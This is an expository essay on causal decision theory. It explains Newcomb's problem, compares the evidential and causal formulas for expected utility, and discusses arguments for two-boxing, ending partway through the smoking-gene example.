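# Causal decision theory and its difficulties with copies and branching worlds

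## What is causal decision theory, and which problem gave rise to it?

Causal decision theory (CDT) is a theory of rational choice that a few philosophers developed in the 1970s and early 1980s. Under CDT, the best act is the one with the best expected causal results. Under its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), the best act is the one you would be gladdest to learn you had done. The two give the same answer in nearly every ordinary decision, since an act that is good news usually does some good as well. They differ when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes, and CDT began as an attempt to work out what a rational person would do in it.

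Theorists on both sides describe a decision in the same terms. The *acts* are the agent's options. The *states* are the ways the rest of the world might be, so far as they bear on the result, and exactly one of them is actual. An act together with a state yields an *outcome*. The agent has a *credence* in each state, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and assigns each outcome a *utility*, a number for how much she wants it. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the credence that goes with it. The philosopher Michael Titelbaum illustrates the calculation with shares that will sell for $100 after a good earnings report and $10 after a bad one. Someone with credence 0.6 in a good report should expect 0.6 × $100 + 0.4 × $10 = $64 a share.

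A rational agent, on either theory, picks the act with the highest expected utility. The dispute is over which credences belong in the sum.

### The student who would not study

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. If she is going to pass, she reasons, studying is wasted effort. If she is going to fail, it is wasted effort too. So she had better not study. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* puts utilities on the four outcomes:

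| | Will pass | Will fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying is better in both columns, by 4 points if the student passes and by 6 if she fails. She is relying on *dominance*. One act dominates another if it is better in every state and the agent cannot affect which state occurs. The principle is sound, but she has misapplied it. Her argument assumes that she would get the same result whether or not she studied, when in fact an evening of studying makes her more likely to pass.

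Using conditional probabilities corrects the mistake. The probability of a state S conditional on an act A, written P(S | A), is P(S & A) divided by P(A), if P(A) is not zero. It measures how confident the agent is in S, supposing she does A. Suppose the student is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

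This is the method of EDT, which Richard Jeffrey gave its classic form in 1965. One attraction is that the agent can divide up the states however she likes, as long as each act and state together settle everything she cares about, because the conditional credences account for any dependence between acts and states. Another is that she does not need the notion of a cause, which many philosophers have found obscure. Bertrand Russell wanted to remove the word from philosophy altogether.

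But a conditional probability measures evidence, and one event can be evidence for another without influencing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin whose bias you don't know. If it lands heads, you should become more confident that it will land heads next time, though the first toss doesn't affect the second. In the student's case the difference doesn't matter, because studying is both a sign of passing and a cause of it.

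### Newcomb's problem

Two boxes stand in front of you. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast what you will do. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was that you would take only that box, and left it empty if the forecast was that you would take both or decide by tossing a coin. The predictor has an excellent record, you know all of this, and you want only the money.

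| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let the predictor be right 99% of the time, whichever way people choose, and let utility go up in step with money. On the supposition that you take one box, your credence that the million is there is 0.99. On the supposition that you take both, it is 0.01. The student's method then gives:

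- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The gap is large, and taking one box would still have the higher expected value if the predictor were much less accurate. If the predictor is right with probability p, the expected value of taking one box is p × $1,000,000, and that of taking both is $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000. These are equal when p is 0.5005, so taking one box comes out ahead at any accuracy above that, which is barely better than a coin toss.

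If the million is in the opaque box, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking only the opaque box pays $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both pays $1,000 and taking one pays nothing. Unlike the student, the agent cannot affect which state she is in, because the predictor finished the work before she began to choose. So whatever credence q she has that the million is there, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 to her and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more. Some people think that an infallible predictor would change this, since the choice would then be between a million and a thousand. The causal theorist replies that a person who takes one box and gets the million would still have done better by taking both.

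So according to evidential decision theory, you should take only the opaque box, because doing so gives you the strongest reason to expect a million dollars. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice cannot change what is in the opaque box and taking the other box adds a thousand dollars.

It is tempting to say that the one-boxer has simply forgotten dominance, or that the two-boxer has forgotten the student. Neither is quite fair. The payoffs also fit a table with different columns, and Robert Nozick, the philosopher who first published the problem, set the two tables side by side:

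| | Prediction is correct | Prediction is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Here neither row is better throughout, so there is no dominance argument. The exam example showed that the states have to be independent of the acts, but, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, "independent" can mean more than one thing. If it means *probabilistically* independent, the right columns are "correct" and "incorrect", not "full" and "empty", because your confidence in the predictor is 99% whichever act you suppose yourself to do. If it means *causally* independent, the right columns are "full" and "empty", because nothing you do now alters the contents of the box. Your act does affect whether the prediction is correct: if the predictor foresaw that you would take one box, you make the prediction right by taking one and wrong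 by taking two. EDT requires probabilistic independence and CDT requires causal independence, so defenders of each theory can accuse the other side of reasoning like the student.

This may be why people continue to disagree about the problem. Martin Gardner put it to the readers of *Scientific American* in July 1973. The following year he gave his column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, over to Nozick, who had read more than 650 pages of their letters. Of the first 148 correspondents who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Another 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, five proposed some way of cheating, and four denied that the predictor could exist. These correspondents were not a random sample. Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way. The article *Newcomb's problem* on Kris Yotam's wiki reports a 2020 survey in which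 39.0% of them chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one. William Newcomb, the physicist who invented the puzzle, would take one box. Benford (2010), who wrote several papers with him, recalls that Newcomb saw no point in fighting a being with godlike powers.

### From a cocktail party to a theory

Newcomb, who worked at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem around 1960. Nozick heard it in 1963 from a mutual friend, Martin David Kruskal of Princeton, at a party he later called the most consequential he had ever attended (*Thinking Inside the Boxes*, Slate, 2002). He discussed it in his dissertation and then in a 1969 essay, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". The two principles, which conflict in Newcomb's problem, are to maximise expected utility, as Jeffrey defined it, and never to choose a dominated act.

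An obvious way to reconcile dominance with Jeffrey's rule is to apply dominance only where the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and Jeffrey's rule everywhere else. Nozick considered this proposal in his essay but rejected it because of an example, which he repeated in Gardner's column. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S carried a gene that kills people in their middle thirties, and a child who inherits the gene also inherits a bent for scholarship. T did not have the gene. The man must choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would be somewhat happier as an academic whether or not he is going to die young. But choosing graduate school would be evidence that he has the gene, so he chooses baseball because he prefers a long life.

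Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice should change his estimate of who his father was, but it can't affect the fact. The probabilities depend on the act, as they do for the student, yet dominance still seems to be the right principle to follow. Nozick concluded that what matters is whether the acts influence or affect the states, so he thought dominance governed Newcomb's problem too.

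Nozick was careful not to claim too much for the gene story. A clear case doesn't settle a hard one that resembles it, because whatever makes the hard case hard might also be a reason to decide it differently. Anyone who offers a parallel must therefore explain why the hard case is less clear, and the explanation must not supply such a reason. Nozick asked the same of the one-boxers who wrote to him, some of whom had claimed that the problem was no different from one in which you choose first, in full view of the predictor. The gene story is a strong argument against deciding by conditional probability alone, but a one-boxer can still look for a relevant difference between a gene and a forecast of one's own reasoning.

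Nozick used the term "influence" but did not build it into a theory of choice. Robert Stalnaker suggested a way to do so in a 1972 letter to David Lewis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed replacing the probability of a state given the act with the probability of the conditional *if I were to do this, that state would obtain*. Taking both boxes is excellent evidence that the opaque box is empty, but it has no effect on the earlier prediction. Your credence that the box would be empty *if you took both* is therefore the same as your credence that it is empty. With these probabilities, the expected payoff of taking both boxes is $1,000 higher than that of taking only the opaque box, so the principle of expected utility agrees with dominance again.

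Allan Gibbard and William Harper made the idea public in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), which they had issued as a Northwestern University discussion paper in January 1976. They start from the observation that a person weighing a major decision asks of each act what would happen if he did it. They separate an act's *value*, its worth as news, from its *utility*, its effectiveness in getting the agent what she wants, and argue that a rational agent maximises utility.

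Brian Skyrms, in 1980, and Lewis, in 1981, soon offered versions that did without the probabilities of conditionals and built the causal facts into their description of the states. Armendt, who later gave the theory a formal foundation, counts these two, Gibbard and Harper's, and one by Howard Sobel as its four early forms. He judges them very much alike in spirit, though different in philosophically significant ways. Lewis's paper, reprinted in a 1988 collection as *Causal decision theory*, was also partly an effort to show that the causal theorists shared one idea and differed mainly in emphasis. It contains the best-known complaint against EDT, that EDT commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Lewis granted there that many philosophers understood the issues very well and still disagreed with him about Newcomb's problem.

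### Why copies and branching worlds test the theory

To use CDT, an agent must distinguish what her act affects from what it doesn't. This looks easy in Newcomb's problem because the prediction lies in the past, assuming that causes can't work backwards in time. Several of Nozick's correspondents thought that such a good predictor might force us to accept backward causation. If a choice did influence an earlier prediction, a causal theorist would take one box as well.

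The sorting also depends on using the right notion of a cause. Gallow (2024), in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, adapts an example in which someone has already thrown a rock that will break a window. If you throw yours, it will knock the other rock aside and break the window instead. Your throw would cause the window to break, but you have no control over whether it breaks, because it will break whether you throw or not. On Gallow's reading, the founders of CDT cared about control and thought an agent should consider only what her choice makes a difference to.

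The philosopher Leslie (1991) imagines a universe with two matching halves, so that he has a duplicate in the far half. If he wants a bird killed there, he can throw a stone at a bird in his own half, because his duplicate will be throwing one too. Nothing passes between the halves, but Leslie holds that the relation between the two throws, which he calls "quasi-causation", is just as good as real causation for getting things done. A causal decision theorist has to deny this and say that the throw is only evidence about what happens to the other bird. The same question arises, with more at stake, when two people who reason alike play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does.

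Duplicates raise a further difficulty about who is acting. The theory evaluates an agent's act by its results, so it assumes that she knows which act is hers. She doesn't know this if she can't tell whether she is the original or the copy, or whether she is facing a choice for the first or second time. In a branching world, such as the one the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics describes, a single person before the choice has many successors after it, and every result that had some chance of happening happens to one of them. This makes it much less clear what her act has changed, and for whom.

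## How does the theory calculate the value of an act?

Causal decision theorists agree that an act's value depends on what it would bring about, but they have turned this idea into several formulas. Gallow shows in *Decision and Foreknowledge* that all of them combine the same three inputs: the agent's credences about how the world is, information about what the act would bring about if the world were that way, and how much she would want the result. For each way the world might be, the agent works out what the act would lead to and how much she would want it. She then averages these values, weighting each by her credence that the world is that way. The formulas differ mainly in how they handle what the act would bring about.

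Newcomb's problem is a convenient example because every version of CDT values taking both boxes at $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box. Let m be whatever credence you have, as you deliberate, that the opaque box is full, and let each dollar be worth one unit of utility.

### Probabilities of counterfactuals

Gibbard and Harper's formula is the most direct. It uses the conditionals that Stalnaker suggested, of the form "if I did A, then O would result". Philosophers call them counterfactuals and write them as A □→ O. On Stalnaker's account, such a conditional is true if O holds in the world most like ours in which the agent does A. If P is the agent's credence and V(O) is how much she values the outcome O, the utility of an act is

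U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × V(O),

where Σ means that she adds up the products for all the possible outcomes. In Newcomb's problem, you would get the million by taking one box only if the box is already full, so your credence in that counterfactual is m. The sums are:

- one box: m × 1,000,000 + (1 − m) × 0 = 1,000,000m
- two boxes: m × 1,001,000 + (1 − m) × 1,000 = 1,000,000m + 1,000

This works only if you evaluate the counterfactuals without *backtracking*. To backtrack is to suppose that the act is different and then revise the past to fit it. Suppose you took both boxes, the predictor is perfect, and you left with $1,000. Gallow observes that many of us can hear two incompatible remarks as true. One is that if you had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and you would have $1 million. The other is that if you had taken one box, that box would still have been empty. The first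 remark involves backtracking. If backtracking were allowed, your credence that taking one box would get you $1 million would be close to 1, and the formula would recommend one-boxing.

Suppose you are standing on a cliff without a parachute. You are sensible and would never jump without one, so in one sense, if you jumped, you would have a parachute. This is no reason to jump. Jumping would be a sign that you had put on a parachute earlier, but it wouldn't cause you to have one. Causal decision theorists therefore rule out backtracking, which is reasoning from an act to what must have happened before it, and hold fixed everything the act does not influence.

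Kevin Dorst (2013) argues that even the counterfactuals in Gibbard and Harper's approach sometimes fail to match the relevant causal relations. If he is right, their followers must either accept a theory that is closer to EDT than it first appears or stop explaining CDT in terms of counterfactuals. They could stipulate that only the non-backtracking reading counts, but this stipulation relies on a prior idea of what an act influences, so counterfactuals can't fully explain that idea.

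Chance causes a separate difficulty. Suppose a bet costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. You would lose either $99 or $100, so you should refuse. But there may be no fact about which way the coin would land if you took the bet. In that case, as Gallow explains, "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" could both be false, and you should have no credence in either. The probabilities then add up to zero instead of one, so the formula values the bet at zero, the same as refusing it. Gibbard and Harper avoided this by assuming that there is always a definite outcome an act would have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they made the assumption to illustrate the theory's main ideas, and other theorists looked for formulas that didn't need it.

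### Skyrms's factors and Lewis's dependency hypotheses

Skyrms's solution was to put the causal information into the states. Let each K be a full specification of the factors that the agent can't influence, and each C a specification of factors that she may influence. The *K-expectation* of an act is

U(A) = Σ P(K) × [Σ P(C | K & A) × V(C & K & A)].

The agent first works out what the act is worth given each K, then averages over the Ks. In the coin example, K includes the fact that the coin is fair, and the Cs are heads and tails. The bet is worth 0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × (−100) = −99.5, so you should refuse it. In Newcomb's problem, the Ks are "full" and "empty", with credences m and 1 − m, and C is the amount you take home. Each K, together with the act, determines that amount, so the sums are the same as Gibbard and Harper's.

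Skyrms still uses a conditional probability, but only after fixing K. Taking one box is evidence that the opaque box is full, but once you assume that it is full, or that it is empty, your choice gives no further evidence about its contents. Hitchcock, in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision-theoretic Causation*, points out that probabilistic theories of causation remove misleading correlations in the same way, by conditioning on a carefully chosen *partition*, a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true.

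Lewis's partition consists of *dependency hypotheses*. A dependency hypothesis is a full statement of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. (If she has a duplicate, she may also need to know which of the two she is.) There are two in Newcomb's problem:

- K₁: I would get $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,001,000 by taking both.
- K₂: I would get nothing by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both.

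Lewis's formula is U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A & K). Your credence is m in K₁ and 1 − m in K₂, so the value of taking both boxes is again $1,000 higher than that of taking one. To handle chancy outcomes, Lewis uses dependency hypotheses that specify the chances each outcome would have if the agent did each act. Even if there is no fact about how the coin would land, it can be a fact that heads would have a chance of 1/2.

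V(A & K) is an average over the worlds in which A and K are both true, weighted by the agent's credences given A and K. It is undefined if she is certain that A and K are not both true. Rabinowicz (2009) explains in *Letters from Long Ago* that Lewis therefore has to assume that she always has some credence, however small, that both are true. Someone who was sure that the predictor was infallible would have zero credence that she takes one box and finds it empty, so she could not use Lewis's formula to choose. Lewis thought such absolute certainty irrational because it amounts to resolving never to change one's mind.

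Skyrms's Ks describe what is outside the agent's control, while Lewis's describe how things depend on what she does. Gallow proves that the two calculations agree if one partition subdivides the other, each K settles the chances once the agent has chosen an act, and her credences match those chances.

### Imaging

You can suppose that something is true in two ways, which Schwarz illustrates in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* with Nazi Germany's attempts to build a nuclear weapon. If you suppose that Germany did have nuclear weapons in 1944, you will conclude that something must have stopped Hitler from using them, since you know he didn't. If you ask what would have happened if Germany had got them, you will probably conclude that he would have used them. Conditional probability captures the first kind of supposition, and *imaging* captures the second.

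To image on an act, the agent takes each world she thinks possible and asks what would happen there if she did the act. She then moves her credence in that world to the world that would result, or divides it among several if the result is a matter of chance. Write v^A(w) for the probability, in world v, that w would be the actual world if she did A. Her imaged credence in w is P^A(w) = Σ P(v) × v^A(w), summed over the worlds v, and the act's utility is

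U(A) = Σ P^A(w) × V(w).

Howard Sobel and James Joyce both defended versions of this formula. Suppose that the predictor is 99% accurate and that you are as likely to take one box as two, so that m is 0.5. The table compares the two ways of supposing that you take both:

| World | Credence now | Conditional on taking both | Imaged on taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, take one | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
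| Full, take both | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Empty, take one | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty, take both | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

If you condition on taking both boxes, you throw out the worlds in which you take one box and scale up the rest, so your credence that the opaque box is full falls from 0.5 to 0.01. Imaging instead moves the credence from each one-box world to the two-box world with the same contents, so your credence that the opaque box is full stays at 0.5. In general, if that credence starts at m, it stays at m whichever act you suppose, so taking one box is worth 1,000,000m and taking both is worth 1,000,000m + 1,000.

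Joyce preferred imaging because he doubted that there is always a fact about what the chances would be. In an example Gallow quotes, Joyce supposes that you had one more child than you ever actually have, and asks what the chance would be of her becoming a dentist. He thinks there is no answer. Lewis's account of dependency hypotheses requires one, whereas Joyce needs only to place limits on the imaged credence. Your imaged credence that an event happens must be at least as high as the chance you expect it to have, and your imaged credence that it doesn't happen must be at least as high as the chance you expect of its not happening.

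Lewis's and Sobel's formulas can also give different values when an agent has a hunch. Suppose you are certain that an act would give you a 1/2 chance of winning $100, but a premonition makes you 80% confident of winning if you do it. The act is worth $80 on Lewis's formula, which uses your credence, and $50 on Sobel's, which uses the chance. If you could have $60 for certain instead, you should take it according to Sobel's formula but not according to Lewis's. Rabinowicz argued that Lewis could not dismiss such hunches as irrational, because Lewis wanted decision theory to advise people on the basis of whatever beliefs they have. Lewis admitted that he had no firm views about these cases and considered them "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems".

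### Does it matter how you divide up the states?

Suppose an agent simplifies the theory by multiplying the value of each outcome by her unconditional credence in the state, with no restriction on what counts as a state. If the states are "full" and "empty", this works, and she takes both boxes. But she could also use "right prediction" and "wrong prediction", the columns of Nozick's second table. If she is 99% confident that the prediction is right, she then gets the same figures as EDT, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, so she takes only one box even though nothing about the boxes has changed.

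Skyrms and Lewis avoid the contradiction by restricting the states. The agent's choice influences whether the prediction is right, so "right" and "wrong" are not factors outside her control, and they don't state how her winnings depend on her choice. With counterfactual probabilities, no restriction is necessary here. If you took one box, the prediction would be right only if the predictor had foreseen one box, which means that the opaque box is full. Your credence that the prediction would be right is therefore m if you took one box and 1 − m if you took both. This gives:

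- one box: m × 1,000,000 + (1 − m) × 0 = 1,000,000m
- two boxes: (1 − m) × 1,000 + m × 1,001,000 = 1,000,000m + 1,000

Imaging has the same advantage, which philosophers call *partition invariance*. Gallow sets out Joyce's proof that the agent can group the worlds however she likes, provided that she also uses imaged credences to average the values within each group. Regrouping the worlds changes the order of addition but not the total. CDT can therefore match EDT in this respect, since EDT also lets the agent choose her own states.

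### Acts as interventions

Another approach represents the decision as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each factor to whatever it directly influences. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from your way of thinking to both your choice and the prediction. The prediction determines the contents of the box, and those contents and your choice determine what you win. If you merely observed your choice, you could reason back along the arrow to your way of thinking, then forward to the prediction and the contents of the box.

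To evaluate an act, you instead imagine an *intervention*, in which you delete the arrow leading into the choice and set the choice yourself. The LessWrong post *Decision theory* compares this to surgery. After the intervention, the choice is no longer evidence about the prediction, so your credence that the box is full remains m. The value of the act is U(A) = Σ P(O | do(A)) × V(O), where P(O | do(A)) is the probability of outcome O after an intervention that sets the act to A. The sums for one box and two are the same as before. In 1994, Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed understanding CDT this way, and Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* later revisited and extended their proposal.

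Deleting the arrow sometimes means letting part of the past change. In an example from Gallow, Santa has left one gift for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a sticker to put on one of them, and an oracle who can see the future tells you that the gift with the sticker will contain the toy. Suppose you put it on your own gift and the toy is there. If you held the oracle's announcement fixed, you would have to say that the toy would have been in your sister's gift if you had put the sticker on hers. But the sticker doesn't move the toy. Gallow recommends supposing that your choice doesn't depend on its causal past, and then working out what else would have to change. The oracle's announcement can change because it is an effect of where you put the sticker, but the contents of the gifts can't, so CDT gives you no reason to prefer either gift.

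### Causal or counterfactual?

None of these formulas requires you to count the effects of your act. In the case of the two rocks, your throw would cause the window to break, but the window would break anyway. If you want it broken and would rather save your energy, then on every version of CDT you should not throw. Hitchcock argued in 2013 that the theory does not use the notion of cause on which your throw causes the window to break. Brian Hedden went further in *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023). He argues that you should evaluate an act by the outcomes that would be likely if you did it, whether or not the act would cause them. He also argues that such a theory is different from a properly causal one, and better.

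Hedden also objects that an act can be part of a good outcome without causing it. In his example, which Gallow discusses, someone can go for a walk or sit at home before dinner. She enjoys walking and prefers cake to jello for dessert, but dinner is already prepared. The walk doesn't cause itself, so a theory that counted only effects would ignore it. Gallow replies that CDT assigns values to combinations of acts and states. Suppose walking and cake together are worth 4, either one alone is worth 2, and having neither is worth 0. If cake and jello are equally likely, walking is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 and staying at home is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. Lewis's formula therefore recommends the walk.

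Gallow thinks the old name is accurate as long as "causal" refers to influence, and your throw has no influence over whether the window breaks. He admits that Lewis and Skyrms sometimes wrote as if they meant ordinary effects, but finds that they wrote about influence and control much more often. They also had a practical reason to avoid the name "counterfactual decision theory", because they wanted to include people who agreed that agents should ignore what they can't influence but analysed influence in some other way.

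Hedden prefers Gibbard and Harper's formula, so he and Gallow disagree more about what to call the theory than about what to do. But Hedden is right that the usual slogan, that CDT favours the act with the best expected causal results, is misleading. It is true only if "results" includes the act itself and excludes anything that would have happened regardless.

### What would have moved you to act differently?

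Schwarz accepts CDT and would take both boxes, but in *Why would you do that?* (2019) he worries about how exactly to spell the theory out. To evaluate an act that you are not going to choose, you have to consider what would happen if you chose it. This is known to be difficult if the laws of nature are deterministic, because either the laws or the distant past would have to be different. Schwarz asks instead what your motive would be for choosing one act when you have every reason to choose another.

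Perhaps your beliefs and desires would have been different if you had acted differently. Suppose you are afraid of heights and sensibly stay away from the edge of a cliff. If you had gone to the edge, you wouldn't have been afraid, and you may well think it would be better to be there without fear than to stay away because of it. The theory would then imply that you should go, even though walking towards the edge wouldn't get rid of your fear. Similarly, Professor Procrastinate declines to write a review because he knows he would never finish it. If he would have had a stronger sense of duty had he accepted, the theory would wrongly imply that he should accept.

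The alternative is to suppose that your motives stay as they are, which seems to follow from the rule about holding fixed whatever the act doesn't influence. But then you would be walking to the edge because of some glitch in your brain. Schwarz thinks you would quickly turn round and seek medical advice, which is not what we have in mind when we ask how good it would be to go. Saying that either might happen would only combine the two problems. The worry doesn't affect the calculation in Newcomb's problem, because the contents of the box are the same whatever your motive. It matters when the motive for an act affects its outcome.

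Gallow replied in the comments that we take some things for granted whenever we suppose that something had been different. When I say that Bob wouldn't have noticed if I had worn a pink shirt today, I am imagining that I put it on this morning, not that my shirt suddenly changed colour. Similarly, we could take for granted that your beliefs and desires would stay the same and that you would keep acting on whatever reason led you to the edge. Gallow acknowledged that this would seem ad hoc without a general theory of what we may take for granted. Schwarz replied that the shirt example involves backtracking, which decision theory does not allow. He also asked what you would be thinking if you had no reason to go to the edge and strong reasons not to. If you noticed that you were making a bizarre mistake, that should trouble you, and if you didn't notice, you would have to be confused about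 your own desires.

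## Why should a rational agent look only at what an act brings about?

Every version of causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes because its inventors designed it to ignore whatever the agent's choice does not influence. Someone who would take only one box can accept all the calculations and still ask why she should ignore what her choice does not influence. To persuade her, causal theorists have looked for premises that she might already accept.

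### What is already in the box

The simplest argument uses dominance:

1. If one act would leave you better off than another in every state, and your choice makes no difference to which state is actual, you should prefer that act.
2. Taking both boxes leaves you $1,000 better off if the opaque box is full, and $1,000 better off if it is empty.
3. Your choice makes no difference to whether the box is full.
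4. So you should take both boxes.

Evidentialists usually reject the first premise, because they require the states to be probabilistically, not just causally, independent of the acts. Lewis thought each side could consistently keep its own view, and called the debate "hopelessly deadlocked".

In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) tries to end the deadlock by arguing that your choice does make a difference to the contents of the box. Suppose you know that a coin is fair, but a reliable crystal ball shows it landing heads. Lewis agreed that you should then be confident of heads, although the chance is only 1/2. Ned Hall suggested that if the crystal ball really is that reliable, the chance of heads isn't 1/2 after all. Price treats causation in the same way. If a supernaturally good predictor makes your choice overwhelming evidence about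 the box, he holds that the contents causally depend on your choice, in a strange way. CDT then recommends taking one box, as EDT does. In more realistic cases, Price thinks evidentialists should agree with the traditional causal theorists.

Price expects his critics to say that he has only changed the meaning of "cause". He replies, in effect, that part of what the word means is that beliefs about causes constrain the conditional credences EDT uses. But this helps only if those credences are the right guide to action, which the causal theorist denies. Gallow argues that foreknowledge of this kind creates no new problem for CDT. He thinks some of the apparent difficulties are really about how to suppose that you had acted differently.

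### What is expected value an expectation of?

Dominance can't support the whole of CDT, because in most decisions no act is best in every state. Andrew Bacon published a more general argument in 2022. Decision theorists tell us to maximise expected value, so there ought to be some quantity we are estimating. Bacon takes this to be an act's *actual value*, roughly the value of what you would in fact get if you did it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he shows that only CDT maximises the expectation of this quantity.

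In Newcomb's problem, for example, the actual value of taking only the opaque box is $1,000,000 if the box is full and zero if it is empty, so EDT's figure of $990,000 is a correct estimate only if your credence that the box is full is 0.99. The actual value of taking both boxes is $1,001,000 if the opaque box is full and $1,000 if it is empty, so EDT's figure of $11,000 is correct only if that credence is 0.01. You can't have both credences at once. EDT compares the estimate you would make after learning that you took one box with the estimate you would make after learning that you took two.

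Bacon's argument assumes that there is a fact about what you would have got from the act you didn't choose, which is doubtful when the result depends on a coin that nobody tossed. It also assumes that a rational agent should care about that fact. Lewis, in a passage that Price quotes, described one-boxers as people who think "if I take one box I will be a millionaire", and two-boxers as people who think about what they *would* lose by leaving the thousand. A one-boxer can say that only the first thought matters to her. She must then give up the idea that expected value is an estimate of what each act is really worth, which is a real drawback but may not change her mind.

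*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proves that CDT does at least as well on average as any rule that always selects the same act, provided that an agent's decision theory affects her payoff only through the act it leads her to choose. Such a rule earns the expected payoff of its one act, while CDT chooses the act with the highest expected payoff. The assumption fails in versions of Newcomb's problem where the predictor examines how people make decisions and fills the boxes accordingly. The complaint that one-boxers are richer comes from cases of this kind.

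### A friend who can see inside

Imagine that a friend helped to prepare the boxes and knows what is in the opaque one. She wants you to get as much money as possible, and you have agreed on a signal by which she can tell you what to take. If the box is empty, she will signal that you should take both, so that you at least get the thousand. If it is full, she will give the same signal, so that you get the thousand as well as the million. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces this argument back to Nozick and sets it out in full:

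1. If you know what a trustworthy and better-informed friend would advise, you should do it.
2. You know that your friend would advise taking both boxes.
3. So you should take both boxes, even if she never signals, and even if she doesn't exist.

The first premise needs some care. Suppose that miners are trapped in one of two shafts that are about to flood, and you don't know which. A fully informed friend would tell you which shaft to block. You may still be right to block neither, since blocking the wrong one would be a disaster. You know that your friend would never advise this, but you don't know which shaft she would tell you to block. In Newcomb's problem, you know that she would advise taking both boxes, because you can see that this is the best choice in light of all the facts without discovering what they are.

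The evidentialist answers that you do not have the friend's information. We normally follow an expert's advice because we learn something from it. If a doctor recommends an operation, for example, we learn that we are probably ill. But your friend would give the same signal whatever she saw, so you learn nothing from it about the box. If you did know the contents, EDT would agree with her. As *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out about a version of the problem with two transparent boxes, your decision gives you no further information about something you can already see. EDT therefore recommends taking both boxes to anyone who has looked and one box to anyone who hasn't.

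This is consistent, but it has an odd consequence, which Skyrms noticed in 1982. Suppose the predictor threatens to show you what is in the opaque box unless you pay $100,000. If you look, you will take both boxes whatever you see. If the predictor is still right 99% of the time, it has probably foreseen this, so EDT gives looking an expected value of $11,000. If you pay, you will take one box, so EDT gives paying an expected value of $990,000 − $100,000 = $890,000. An evidentialist would therefore pay $100,000 to avoid learning something she wants to know. A causal theorist would pay nothing, because she will take both boxes whether or not she looks.

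### Free information

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that looking at evidence before choosing cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility, provided that gathering it has no downside. You can always ignore what you learn and do what you would have done anyway, so you switch only if another act now looks better. When you average over everything you might learn, choosing afterwards is therefore at least as good as choosing now.

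Skyrms observes that the theorem treats learning as becoming certain of some proposition and updating on it, although experience does not always provide such a proposition. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists other assumptions, including that the agent's plans remain consistent over time and that the states are independent of her acts. Guarantees of this kind fail in games without that independence. The theorem also assumes that the options are the same whether or not the agent learns, so it doesn't rule out a causal theorist paying not to hear about a bet that a predictor had designed for her to lose.

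In Newcomb's problem, the evidentialist would like to look inside the opaque box and then take only that box, but she knows that once she has looked, EDT will recommend taking both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Nielsen's (2024) general proof that only CDT respects the value of information.

I think this is a better argument against EDT than dominance is, because the principle that you shouldn't pay to avoid free evidence does not mention causes. But an evidentialist can reply that the principle is plausible because in ordinary life our choices are not evidence about the states we are trying to learn about. When our choices are evidence about those states, looking can be bad news, and she takes that as a reason not to look. Nielsen's result counts against her only if the principle still holds in those cases.

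### A gene for smoking

Nobody has ever faced Newcomb's predictor, so causal theorists also use examples in which a medical condition and a habit have a common cause. The standard one dates from the 1950s, when it became widely known that smokers had much higher rates of cancer, and tobacco companies suggested that a gene might cause both cancer and the desire to smoke. Smoking does cause cancer, but the philosophical question is what you should do if you believe the companies' story.

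Suppose you enjoy smoking a little and would hate to have cancer. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns these utilities:

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −9 | 1 |
| Don't smoke | −10 | 0 |

You are sure that smoking has no effect on your health, but it is a sign of the gene. Your credence that you will get cancer is 0.8 on the supposition that you smoke and 0.2 on the supposition that you don't. EDT gives:

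- smoking: 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7
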